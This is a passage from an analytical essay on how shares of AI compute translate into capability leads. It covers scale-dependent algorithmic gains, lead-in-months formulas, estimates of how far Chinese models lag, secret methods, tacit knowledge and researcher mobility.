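The estimates above assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while looking for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain.

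They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component to see how much it matters. In a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced single components with older versions and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. For example, a newer way of encoding the order of words improved efficiency by 44% over the original, and a newer activation function (the simple formula each artificial neuron applies) improved it by 17%.

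The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four improvements made since 2017 predicted a 3.55-fold gain, but reversing all four at once showed a combined gain of only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse than it did in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit, so the test would overstate the modern engine's advantage.

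Small improvements like these can't add up to a 22,000-fold gain, so the researchers trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and compared how each improved with compute. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) were a standard design for language models before the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage keeps widening as compute grows because its error falls faster.

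Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute of notable models in 2023, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold efficiency gain. A change in how developers divide compute between larger models and more training text gives another 3.7-fold gain. Influential advice from 2020 had favoured models that were too large for their training text, and researchers corrected it in 2022. The efficiency lost by following that advice also grows with scale. All other improvements contribute 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the gains add rather than multiply.

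These totals are rough. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight old chips. Reaching 2023 levels meant extending the LSTM trend to roughly 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM run. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the extended lines still matching the measurements at $10^{16}$ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes remain the largest source of progress across that range, so their importance is more credible than the figure of 3,360.

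If the finding is right, new methods have helped developers with a lot of compute more than others. A decade of better algorithms multiplied effective compute by thousands at the frontier, but may have multiplied it by only 20 in training runs of about $10^{16}$ FLOP. That is less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues credit to hardware progress over ten years.

The fitted slopes also show that switching from LSTMs to transformers increased the advantage of having more compute than a rival, even when every developer switches. With three times a rival's compute, a developer would have about 7% less reducible error (the part that training can reduce) if both used LSTMs, and about 10% less if both used transformers.

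A shared improvement in methods can help the largest developer most, but effective shares show this only if the analyst measures against an old method. Suppose developers A, B and C have raw shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, and all three switch from LSTMs to transformers. If effective compute means the amount an LSTM would need to perform equally well, A's share rises to about 70% and the other two fall to about 15% each. If it means the amount a transformer would need, the shares stay at 60%, 20% and 20%. Measured against the old method, a shared improvement leaves the shares unchanged only if it multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale.

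The choice of reference affects growth rates just as strongly. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers built from many small "experts", like DeepSeek-V3. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twofold relative to ordinary transformers. A recent reference is better for comparing today's developers, since none of them would go back to LSTMs. With such a reference, raw and effective shares of compute differ only because of efficiency gains that are private to a developer, or that are shared but still depend on scale.

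Compute may also help developers find algorithms that pay off only in very large runs. These can look unremarkable in a small test, so a lab with few chips might reasonably drop them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that a government probably couldn't slow algorithmic progress without restricting compute. Both points support tracking compute.

It is less clear whether gains still grow with scale. The two large gains date from 2017 and 2022, and the experiments leave out methods invented after 2023. In the programming contest that Gundlach studied, recent improvements helped smaller models slightly more than larger ones. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than gains that depend on scale. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training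 behind reasoning models, may depend on scale, but Gundlach and colleagues did not test it.

### Reaching old capabilities and new ones

Even an efficiency gain that is worth the same to every developer changes what each can do. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish an access effect, which lets more actors reach a given capability, from a performance effect, which lets each actor get a better model from the compute it has. The richest actors benefit from the performance effect by reaching new capabilities first.

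Suppose three developers can use up to $10^{26}$, $10^{25}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP for a training run, and it takes $10^{25}$ FLOP to train a model that can find serious software flaws on its own. The first two developers can train one. If better methods then make training ten times more efficient for all three, the requirement falls to $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the third developer can train one too. The first developer can now train a model that would have taken $10^{27}$ FLOP with the old methods, which is more than any of them could use.

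The gain leaves the developers' shares of compute at about 90%, 9% and 1%, but the third developer can now attack other people's software. If that ability is enough to coerce a hospital or a small government, the third developer has gained power even though its share is still 1%.

Gains that grow with scale would delay the third developer. If the new method multiplied effective compute by ten in the first developer's runs but only by five in the third's, the third would have the equivalent of $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, half of what it needs.

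## How large a lead in capability a lead in compute buys

A developer with a hundred times its rival's compute doesn't get a model a hundred times as good, because the scaling laws that link training compute to a model's error have diminishing returns. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version:

$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

Here $L$ is the error in predicting text and $C$ is training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Each doubling of compute lowers the rest of the error by about 10%. A developer with five times its rival's compute would have about 22% less of this remaining error, and would need 25 times its rival's compute to cut what remained by another 22%.

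Users care more about what a model can do than about how well it predicts text. In the method that Ho and colleagues developed for the ECI, a model's odds of success on a benchmark are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{a(\theta - d)}$$

where $p$ is its expected score, $\theta$ its capability, $d$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ how sharply scores rise with capability. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds by the same factor. If each doubling of effective compute does so too, capability must rise with the logarithm of effective compute:

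$$\theta = k \ln C_{\text{eff}} + \text{constant}$$

The record of leading models roughly fits a logarithmic rule. Effective compute has grown exponentially, so if capability rises with the logarithm of compute, it should rise in a straight line. The best ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. But Epoch AI puts the earlier rate, for models without a reasoning stage, at only 6 points a year. The rule may therefore hold for a while and then change when developers find a new way to train.

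Logarithmic returns to compute can still have large practical effects. Ho and colleagues found that the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long it takes a person, grows exponentially with capability. They estimate that five times the compute adds 0.27 units of capability, which corresponds to tasks about 2.7 times as long. If one model can do four-hour tasks on its own, a model with five times the compute could do tasks of about eleven hours.

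### The ratio to the nearest rival

The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the gap in capability between actors A and B is

$$\theta_A - \theta_B = k \ln\frac{C_A}{C_B}$$

A country with 75% of the world's compute has five times as much as a rival with 15%, and a country with 30% has five times as much as a rival with 6%. If the rule holds, both countries should have the same lead in capability over their rivals. To work out an actor's lead, we therefore need to know the nearest rival's share as well as the actor's own.

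By contrast, the amount of AI work an actor can run rises roughly in proportion to its compute. If both countries used their chips in the same way, the one with 75% of the compute could run 2.5 times as many AI workers as the one with 30%. Compute share therefore reflects the volume of AI work more directly than it reflects a lead in model quality.

### From a ratio to a number of months

Suppose that effective training compute grows by a factor of $G$ each year for both actors, and the leader has $R$ times as much as its rival. The rival reaches the leader's present level after $T$ years, when its own growth has made up the ratio. That happens when $G^T = R$, so

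$$T = \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

The calculations here use 4.5-fold annual growth in raw training compute, which is between the fourfold growth implied by Sastry and colleagues' six-month doubling time and the fivefold growth that Gundlach and colleagues use. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, $G$ is 13.5, and a fivefold advantage in compute gives a lead of 7.4 months. The table shows how the lead in months changes with the compute ratio and the rate of efficiency gains.

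| Ratio of compute | No efficiency gain | 3× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| 7 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| 13 | 20.5 | 11.8 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 36.7 | 21.2 | 16.8 |

Published estimates of America's compute advantage over China include ratios of 5, 7 and 13, so the predicted lead can range from about seven months to almost twelve depending on the estimate used. Faster progress shortens the lead in months because the rival reaches the leader's current capability sooner.

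An actor with a larger share of compute can have a shorter lead. With threefold efficiency gains, an actor with 40% of compute would be less than three weeks ahead of a rival with 35%, while an actor with 10% would be more than ten months ahead of a rival with 1%. If the actors with 40% and 35% merged and the next largest had 25%, the merged actor would lead by five months. The merger would less than double the larger partner's share but make its lead about eight times as long.

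The formula's most doubtful assumption is that the two sides' training runs differ by the same ratio as their total stocks of chips. If only the top project on each side counts, the formula gives a lead of two or three months instead of seven, based on the AI Futures Project's forecast that the American project will have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute.

The formula also assumes that both sides have equally good methods at any given time, that neither copies the other's models, and that their compute grows at the same rate. If the leader's training compute grew fivefold a year and the rival's fourfold, the lead would lengthen by about a month every year. Finally, the formula assumes that capability keeps rising at a steady rate with the logarithm of compute.

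### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI has measured how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model then available and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better. The lag is the time since that date. Scores within one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index count as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

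Others have since made their own estimates. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a study by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), compares models on the ECI and on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. Stanford University's annual AI Index, summarised in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), uses Arena, a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers.

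| Estimate | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models on the ECI, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek | Its own V4, April 2026 | 3–6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Leading open Chinese models, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's method applied to its September scores | Kimi K3 | 4.4 months at release in July, 5.9 by 1 September |
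| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | Arena ratings, March 2026 | 2.7% of the rating |

Part of the disagreement comes from which model represents China. CAISI used DeepSeek V4, which it called the most capable Chinese model to date, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores higher on the ECI, at 151.0 to V4's 149.2. By Epoch AI's method, V4 was about six and a half months behind at release and Kimi K2.6 was five. CAISI's estimate was fair for DeepSeek but probably too high for China as a whole.

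The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when two models are equal. V4 scores just below GPT-5, and without the one-point allowance its lag would be eight and a half months. In a separate study of models that anyone can download, the best of which are mostly Chinese, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. It counted a model as caught up if the model scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

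Models rank differently on different tests. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 nearly matches the best American models in mathematics but does worse in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development, The Decoder reports. DeepSeek had compared V4's reasoning and agentic performance with those of GPT-5.2 and models of similar age, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI placed V4 closer to GPT-5, which is four months older than GPT-5.2. scaling01 considers Artificial Analysis's index a better measure of everyday usefulness than of general capability, because agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of it.

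Stanford's "near-parity" is the hardest result to compare with the others. According to an AI-generated digest on Caixin Global's page, Claude Opus 4.6 had an Arena rating of 1,503 in March 2026, 2.7% above the best Chinese model. That is a gap of about 40 points, which means people would prefer Claude's answer to the Chinese model's roughly 56% of the time. The percentage means little because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6% without any change in the models. The digest also gives a gap of 0.4% for February 2025, so on this measure China had fallen further behind by March 2026.

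A country's lag also grows by a day for each day it releases nothing better, so an estimate made on the day of a strong release will make the country look closer to the frontier than it usually is. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Public releases may not show the real gap either. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview at least six weeks before the company announced the model in April 2026. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the lead of closed models, because companies don't always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests.

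The rival may need more or less time to reach the leader's current level than the leader took to get there from the rival's current level. The formula treats the two times as equal because it assumes that both sides improve at the same steady rate. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI at release, but projected that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, eleven months after its announcement.

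Later reports disagree on whether the gap is narrowing. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap in October at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. That can't be the lowest on Arena, where the gap was 0.4% in February 2025. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months because of export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

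### Why a matching number is weak evidence

The formula's 7.4 months is close to Epoch AI's average of seven, but this doesn't confirm the formula, because its inputs are uncertain enough to produce widely different answers. It gives a lead of about seven weeks for a twofold compute advantage with 50-fold efficiency gains, and 20 months for a 13-fold advantage with no gains. Every lag in the table that is measured in months, except the lowest, falls within that range.

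The agreement is also weaker for individual training runs than for national stocks of compute. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 14 times its estimate for Alibaba's best model of the previous month. The formula would give GPT-5 a lead of a year, but a Chinese model passed GPT-5's ECI score after eight months. The formula does worse with Grok 4, which took roughly 120 times as much compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, again by a speculative estimate. That should have put Grok 4 22 months ahead, but Kimi K2 Thinking came within a point of its score in four months.

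American developers provide another test. The next table shows how far behind OpenAI each is predicted to be, based on Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each was using at the end of 2025 and $G = 13.5$. The last column converts the gap in their best ECI scores at the end of August 2026 into months, at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Compute relative to OpenAI | Predicted months behind | Measured months behind |
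|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 91% | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Anthropic | 68% | 1.8 | 0.7 ahead |
| Meta | 57% | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 36% | 4.7 | 4.8 |

The formula's prediction for SpaceXAI is almost perfect, but its other three predictions are off by two and a half to three and a half months. SpaceXAI alone might have made the formula look precise. The national comparison could mislead in the same way, since it covers only one pair of countries.

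China's lag may also be short for reasons that the formula leaves out. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies said that Chinese developers had used distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times. If distillation helped substantially, the lag should grow when American companies block it, even if neither side's compute changes. Checking whether the lag changes in this way would test the formula better than estimating the average lag again.

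### The case that small budgets catch up

Gundlach and colleagues go further and argue that even an exponentially growing advantage in compute eventually buys little. They compare a leader that keeps increasing its spending with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better methods. The difference in their errors after $t$ years is

$$\Delta L = A\left[(g_a g_h)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha} - A\left[(g_a g_h g_i)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha}$$

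Here $C_0$ is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start, about $10^{20}$ FLOP, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are the scaling law's constants, 1070 and 0.155. Each year, hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar ($g_h$), methods become 2.8 times as efficient ($g_a$), and the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 ($g_i$).

At first the leader pulls ahead, because its compute grows much faster. Later both errors approach the floor of 1.7, and the gap between them has to close. It is widest at

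$$t^* = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{\ln(g_a g_h g_i)}{\ln(g_a g_h)}\right] \approx 3.3 \text{ years}$$

after the small budget was state of the art. By then the leader spends about $70,000 on a training run and its error is lower by 0.20. After ten years it spends about $340 million, and its advantage has shrunk to 0.09. The timing depends heavily on the scaling law. With the smaller exponent that researchers had estimated in 2020, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

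The same equation implies that the leader's advantage in time keeps growing. After 3.3 years, the small developer would need another 3.1 years to reach the level the leader had reached by then, and after ten years it would need another 9.3. The lead shrinks only when measured by error. On a scale like the ECI, where capability rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling, the lead would keep growing. The central question is therefore whether error or the ECI better represents what AI can do for its owner.

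Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons for trusting error as a measure of capability. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, follow an S-shaped curve as error falls, so the gap in scores also opens and then closes. However, they set the top of the curve at about 80% because no model in their data scored higher, and any such ceiling guarantees that scores converge. They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts it better. With their numbers, this rises only from about 13 tokens when the gap is widest to 30 after ten years, so the observer could still tell the models apart within a sentence or two.

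Their check against real models gave mixed results, and they call the data inconclusive. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best caught up quickly with the best models at any price. This supports their related claim that people with a fixed budget for running models gain even faster than people with a fixed budget for training them. But it doesn't show that small developers can train competitive models, since large companies may have trained the cheap ones. When they compared small open models with the leaders, using size as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

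The argument applies better to a university or small company than to China, whose training budgets are also growing. If it is right, compute share exaggerates how far behind small actors are on everyday tasks, because their models could become good enough for most purposes even as their share of the world's compute fell towards zero.

### When a short lead is enough

Gundlach and colleagues name two cases in which their conclusion may fail, one of which is training that goes beyond imitating human text. The floor in their equation exists because a model can at best predict human text perfectly. Reinforcement learning and artificial training data can teach skills that few or no people have, so the floor may not apply, and they say they are uncertain what happens then. Most of the recent rise in the ECI has come from models trained this way.

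In a contest, a small advantage in capability can decide who wins. A model that won 56% of single rounds would win a 101-round match nearly nine times in ten. In competitive games, a player whose compute kept growing exponentially might keep getting further ahead, although returns may diminish as both sides approach perfect play.

Long tasks also magnify small differences between models. Suppose a break-in requires 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed in about 36% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed in about 12%. Gundlach and colleagues modelled tasks with several steps and likewise found that the more steps a task had, the longer the largest developers kept an advantage.

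The most serious problem with inferring power from an average lead is that some capabilities have a threshold. A model slightly too weak to get into a well-defended network is almost useless for that purpose, while a slightly better one might get into many. The leader's advantage may therefore have little political value until it crosses such a threshold, and a month later it may be the only actor able to use the capability, even though its compute and its lead on the index have not changed much.

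Whether a lead in capability is decisive depends on how long the leader needs to act. Suppose a government faction needs three months to use a new hacking capability against its opponents. With a lead of 7.4 months, it could finish more than four months before anyone else had the same capability. A lead of two months would be too short, unless the faction's opponents were slow to respond. The faction might need less time if AI did much of the planning, and its lead could grow if the AI sped up research.

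The leader can reach a threshold first and still not win. Defenders may be able to disconnect their systems or repair them with weaker models. The leader may not realise what its model can do, or may hesitate to use it while others could retaliate by ordinary means. But a rival that catches up later can't always undo what the leader did in the meantime. Gundlach and colleagues expect capabilities to converge, but warn that small groups could accumulate power while large developers are still well ahead.

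## Unpublished techniques, tacit knowledge and researchers

Estimating a lead in months from compute alone means assuming that both sides have equally good methods. Developers publish only some of their methods. They keep others in private code, and they rely on skills their researchers have never written down. Chip counts don't measure any of this, so a developer could be well ahead of or well behind the position its compute share suggests.

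*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much of the difference in performance between language models came from compute and how much from other causes, including the methods of particular developers. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

### Splitting performance into four parts

They scored each model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU general knowledge test, and fitted this equation:

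$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the model's score corrected for guessing, so the left side is its log odds of success. $C$ is training compute, and $\delta_t$ is shared progress, or how much better models from period $t$ do than earlier ones with the same compute. The term $\nu_j$ is developer $j$'s average advantage, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder specific to each model.

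Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by $\beta_c = 0.79$. Any other effect can therefore be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. A developer's effect, for example, is worth a factor of

$$M = 10^{\nu_j/\beta_c}$$

Microsoft's effect of 1.41 makes its models perform as if they had about 60 times the compute of similar models from small developers.

Shared progress raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the whole period. Efficiency differed by up to 61-fold between developers, and among models from the same developer it differed 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance and developer effects about 14%, while 47% was specific to individual models.

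Compute matters more among the best models. The top model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the top model of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first score and 88% of the second to scale. These percentages depend on which amount of compute is used as the baseline, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero.

The change from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 doesn't have this problem. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold, which added 2.9 to the log-odds, more than the total increase of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and developer effects added 0.3. The model effect subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 was by Meta's.

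Efficiency mattered far more for modest capabilities. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and private and shared methods contributed about equally to the fall. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay dominant at the frontier without better access to compute, and that private methods mostly help developers build smaller, cheaper models.

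### Explaining a lead over a rival

The frontier result explains why the best models of 2025 beat the best models of 2023, but it is much less useful for working out which of two rivals is ahead. If both had increased their compute 5,000-fold, compute would explain nearly all of each rival's progress but none of the difference between them.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. If its training runs were larger by the same ratio, the regression would predict an advantage of 0.14 in log-odds, enough to raise a score from 80% to 82%. The 41-fold spread between models from one developer corresponds to 1.27 in log-odds, which would raise the same score to about 93%. Compute could therefore explain most past progress at the frontier and still be a poor predictor of which of two well-equipped labs will build the better model next.

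The 61-fold figure compares Microsoft and Nvidia with small developers, mostly on small models, so it doesn't describe such a contest either. The next table uses the study's coefficients to compare leading developers with Meta, first in the full sample and then among the 61 larger models from major developers.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to Meta, all models | Larger models only |
|---|---|---|
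| Google | 1.3× | 8× |
| Anthropic | 1.8× | 18× |
| OpenAI | 2.2× | 31× |
| xAI | 2.8× | 52× |

In the first column, the five developers differ in efficiency by about as much as they differed in compute at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. The second column suggests that differences in efficiency matter far more than differences in compute. Both columns are imprecise. In the full sample, the effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and OpenAI's advantage over small developers could be anything from a fifth to more than 500-fold. The study also ranks xAI as the most efficient of the five, whereas Epoch AI suspects that xAI wasted compute on Grok 3.

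The compute figures for large closed models are estimates made by outsiders, which is part of the problem. The study puts GPT-4.5 at about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, 60 times Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but probably not 60 times less.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these estimates and still found that scale was the largest source of progress. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which they put at $10^{25.8}$ FLOP. That figure fits their formula only if it includes all 671 billion of V3's parameters, but the model uses just 37 billion for each token. Counting only those gives about $10^{24.5}$ FLOP. The log-odds rose by about 1.8 from Llama 2 to V3. With the lower FLOP figure, scale's contribution to that rise would fall from 1.5 to 0.5, assuming that $\beta_c$ stayed the same. The correction would also make DeepSeek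 look much more efficient than the study's estimate of 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers.

The individual model effects also reflect factors other than know-how, including errors in the compute estimates and extra training for particular subjects. These may be why the 41-fold spread grows to 186-fold on a mathematics test. Many of the 809 models are adapted versions of others, since 770 entries on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data trace back to 211 base models. A developer's apparent efficiency can also depend on a rival's compute if the developer's models learned from the rival's outputs.

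Finally, the study ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, because the data don't include the compute those models use while working on an answer. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, progress at the frontier depended less on scale. Reasoning models have produced most of the gains since March 2025. The study is good evidence that a developer needed a lot of compute to reach the frontier before 2025, but it can't show how much of today's lead comes from unpublished methods.

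### Knowledge that documents don't carry

Even a complete set of a developer's documents might not be enough to reproduce its work. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire by practice and can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. It draws on interviews with American weapons designers and the history of countries that tried to build a bomb after the United States.

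The physics was largely known by 1943. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, had thought about six people could solve the theoretical design problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the study. Much of the extra work was engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and finding crucibles that could hold molten plutonium.

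In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. They had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and the engineering gave them the most trouble. Britain had an even better start, since more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and helped to compile a manual from memory. Britain still took five years to build its bomb. The British knew what the parts were but often not how to make them, and they eventually changed the design.

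These delays reflect more than a lack of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce plutonium, and a shortage of plutonium is more like a shortage of chips than a shortage of know-how. Britain had less money and struggled to get skilled staff released from other work.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a better case because it didn't have to create a plutonium industry and its staff could consult Los Alamos's diagrams and data. Yet its first two nuclear tests failed in 1953, and it had no success until 1955. This case is also imperfect, since Livermore had deliberately chosen a different design and relations between the two laboratories were poor.

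Some historical evidence also counts against a strong version of the argument. The first nuclear tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the skills are so hard to recreate. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* concedes that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. The need to acquire tacit knowledge seems to have delayed new nuclear powers but not stopped them.

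AI differs from bomb design in ways that should make copying easier. Someone who steals a program can run it, while someone who steals a drawing of a bomb still has to cast and machine the parts. AI researchers can also test many ideas in small experiments, whereas nuclear tests were rare and expensive. And AI researchers often move to a direct competitor, but no Los Alamos scientist joined the Soviet project.

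The comparison fits better for the largest training runs, which cost so much that few people have ever managed one. Managing one means keeping tens of thousands of chips working together, recovering from hardware failures, and judging whether a technique that worked in a small model will work in a large one. People probably learn much of this on the job. DeepSeek's failed run in mid-2025, while switching to different chips, suggests that even an experienced team can lose some of its skill when the equipment changes.

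### How quickly methods leak

Rivals have copied some of the most important advances in AI within months. OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained o1, the first reasoning model, but DeepSeek had a comparable model a few months later. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) cites this as evidence that it is hard to stop outsiders from working out a method. Epoch AI notes that several other laboratories also followed o1 within months, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, seven months after its release.

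Knowing that something is possible can speed up imitation. Once o1 was public, other laboratories knew that training a model to reason was worth the money, even though they didn't have the details. A method that halves the cost of training gives rivals no such clue, because the finished model may look much like any other. The famous cases of rapid copying are a biased sample because they involve advances that anyone could see in a product. We know far less about how long less visible advances stay secret.

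Leading companies now publish fewer research papers and increasingly keep new methods private for commercial reasons. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that the security of these secrets is probably more neglected than that of the models themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) mentions a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed details of how the company developed its AI.

A company that learns a competitor's secret technique still needs time to use it. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that knows exactly how a new model works but needs three months to train its own, while the leader keeps improving. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so imitation hasn't removed their need to find out what works. Rich laboratories also learn methods from poorer ones by reading their papers.

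A developer's existing secrets lose their value as rivals learn them, but an ability to keep finding new ones can preserve its lead. Suppose its own discoveries multiply its efficiency by $g$ each year, and rivals learn each discovery after $\tau$ years. At any moment, only the discoveries of the last $\tau$ years are still private, so the private gain is

$$M_{\text{private}} = g^{\tau}$$

If a developer's discoveries double its efficiency every year and each leaks after six months, the developer has a steady advantage of about 1.4-fold. If it stops making discoveries, the advantage is gone six months later. To offset a rival's threefold lead in compute, it would have to keep each discovery secret for about 19 months. If the rival's own discoveries improved its efficiency 1.5-fold a year and stayed secret for just as long, the developer would have to keep each of its discoveries secret for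 nearly four years.

This may explain why private advantages seem to last even though individual methods leak quickly. Mertens and colleagues infer from the developer effects in their regression that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. But the regression estimates a single average advantage for each developer over the whole period. A company that keeps one method secret for two years could therefore have the same average as a company that finds a new method every few months. Only the second would be likely to keep its advantage after its current methods leaked.

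### What an employee can take to a rival

Researchers take some private knowledge with them whenever they change jobs, and the law does little to stop it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that trade-secret law doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. Former employees can therefore use the judgement they gained from writing a company's code, though they may not take the code itself.

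xAI tested this boundary when it sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. She dismissed an amended version in June and didn't allow another. Asking a new hire about past work is a routine part of recruitment and doesn't amount to encouraging theft, she reasoned, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

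The ruling concerned xAI's allegations against OpenAI, so it isn't evidence of how much useful knowledge the eight took with them. It does make it harder for an AI company to stop a rival from recruiting a whole group of its researchers. Companies still try, and Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that they are turning to trade secret suits because engineers are in great demand and AI technologies have little other legal protection.

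A larger case, Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, concerns consumer hardware more than AI methods. Apple alleges that job candidates were told to bring prototypes and design files to interviews, according to Mondaq's *Apple, OpenAI, And High-Tech Poaching*. OpenAI has said that it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. In October it alleged that one of its former employees had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). An employee who takes files or prototypes leaves evidence that a court can examine, but one who takes only tacit knowledge rarely does.

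### Whether researchers follow compute

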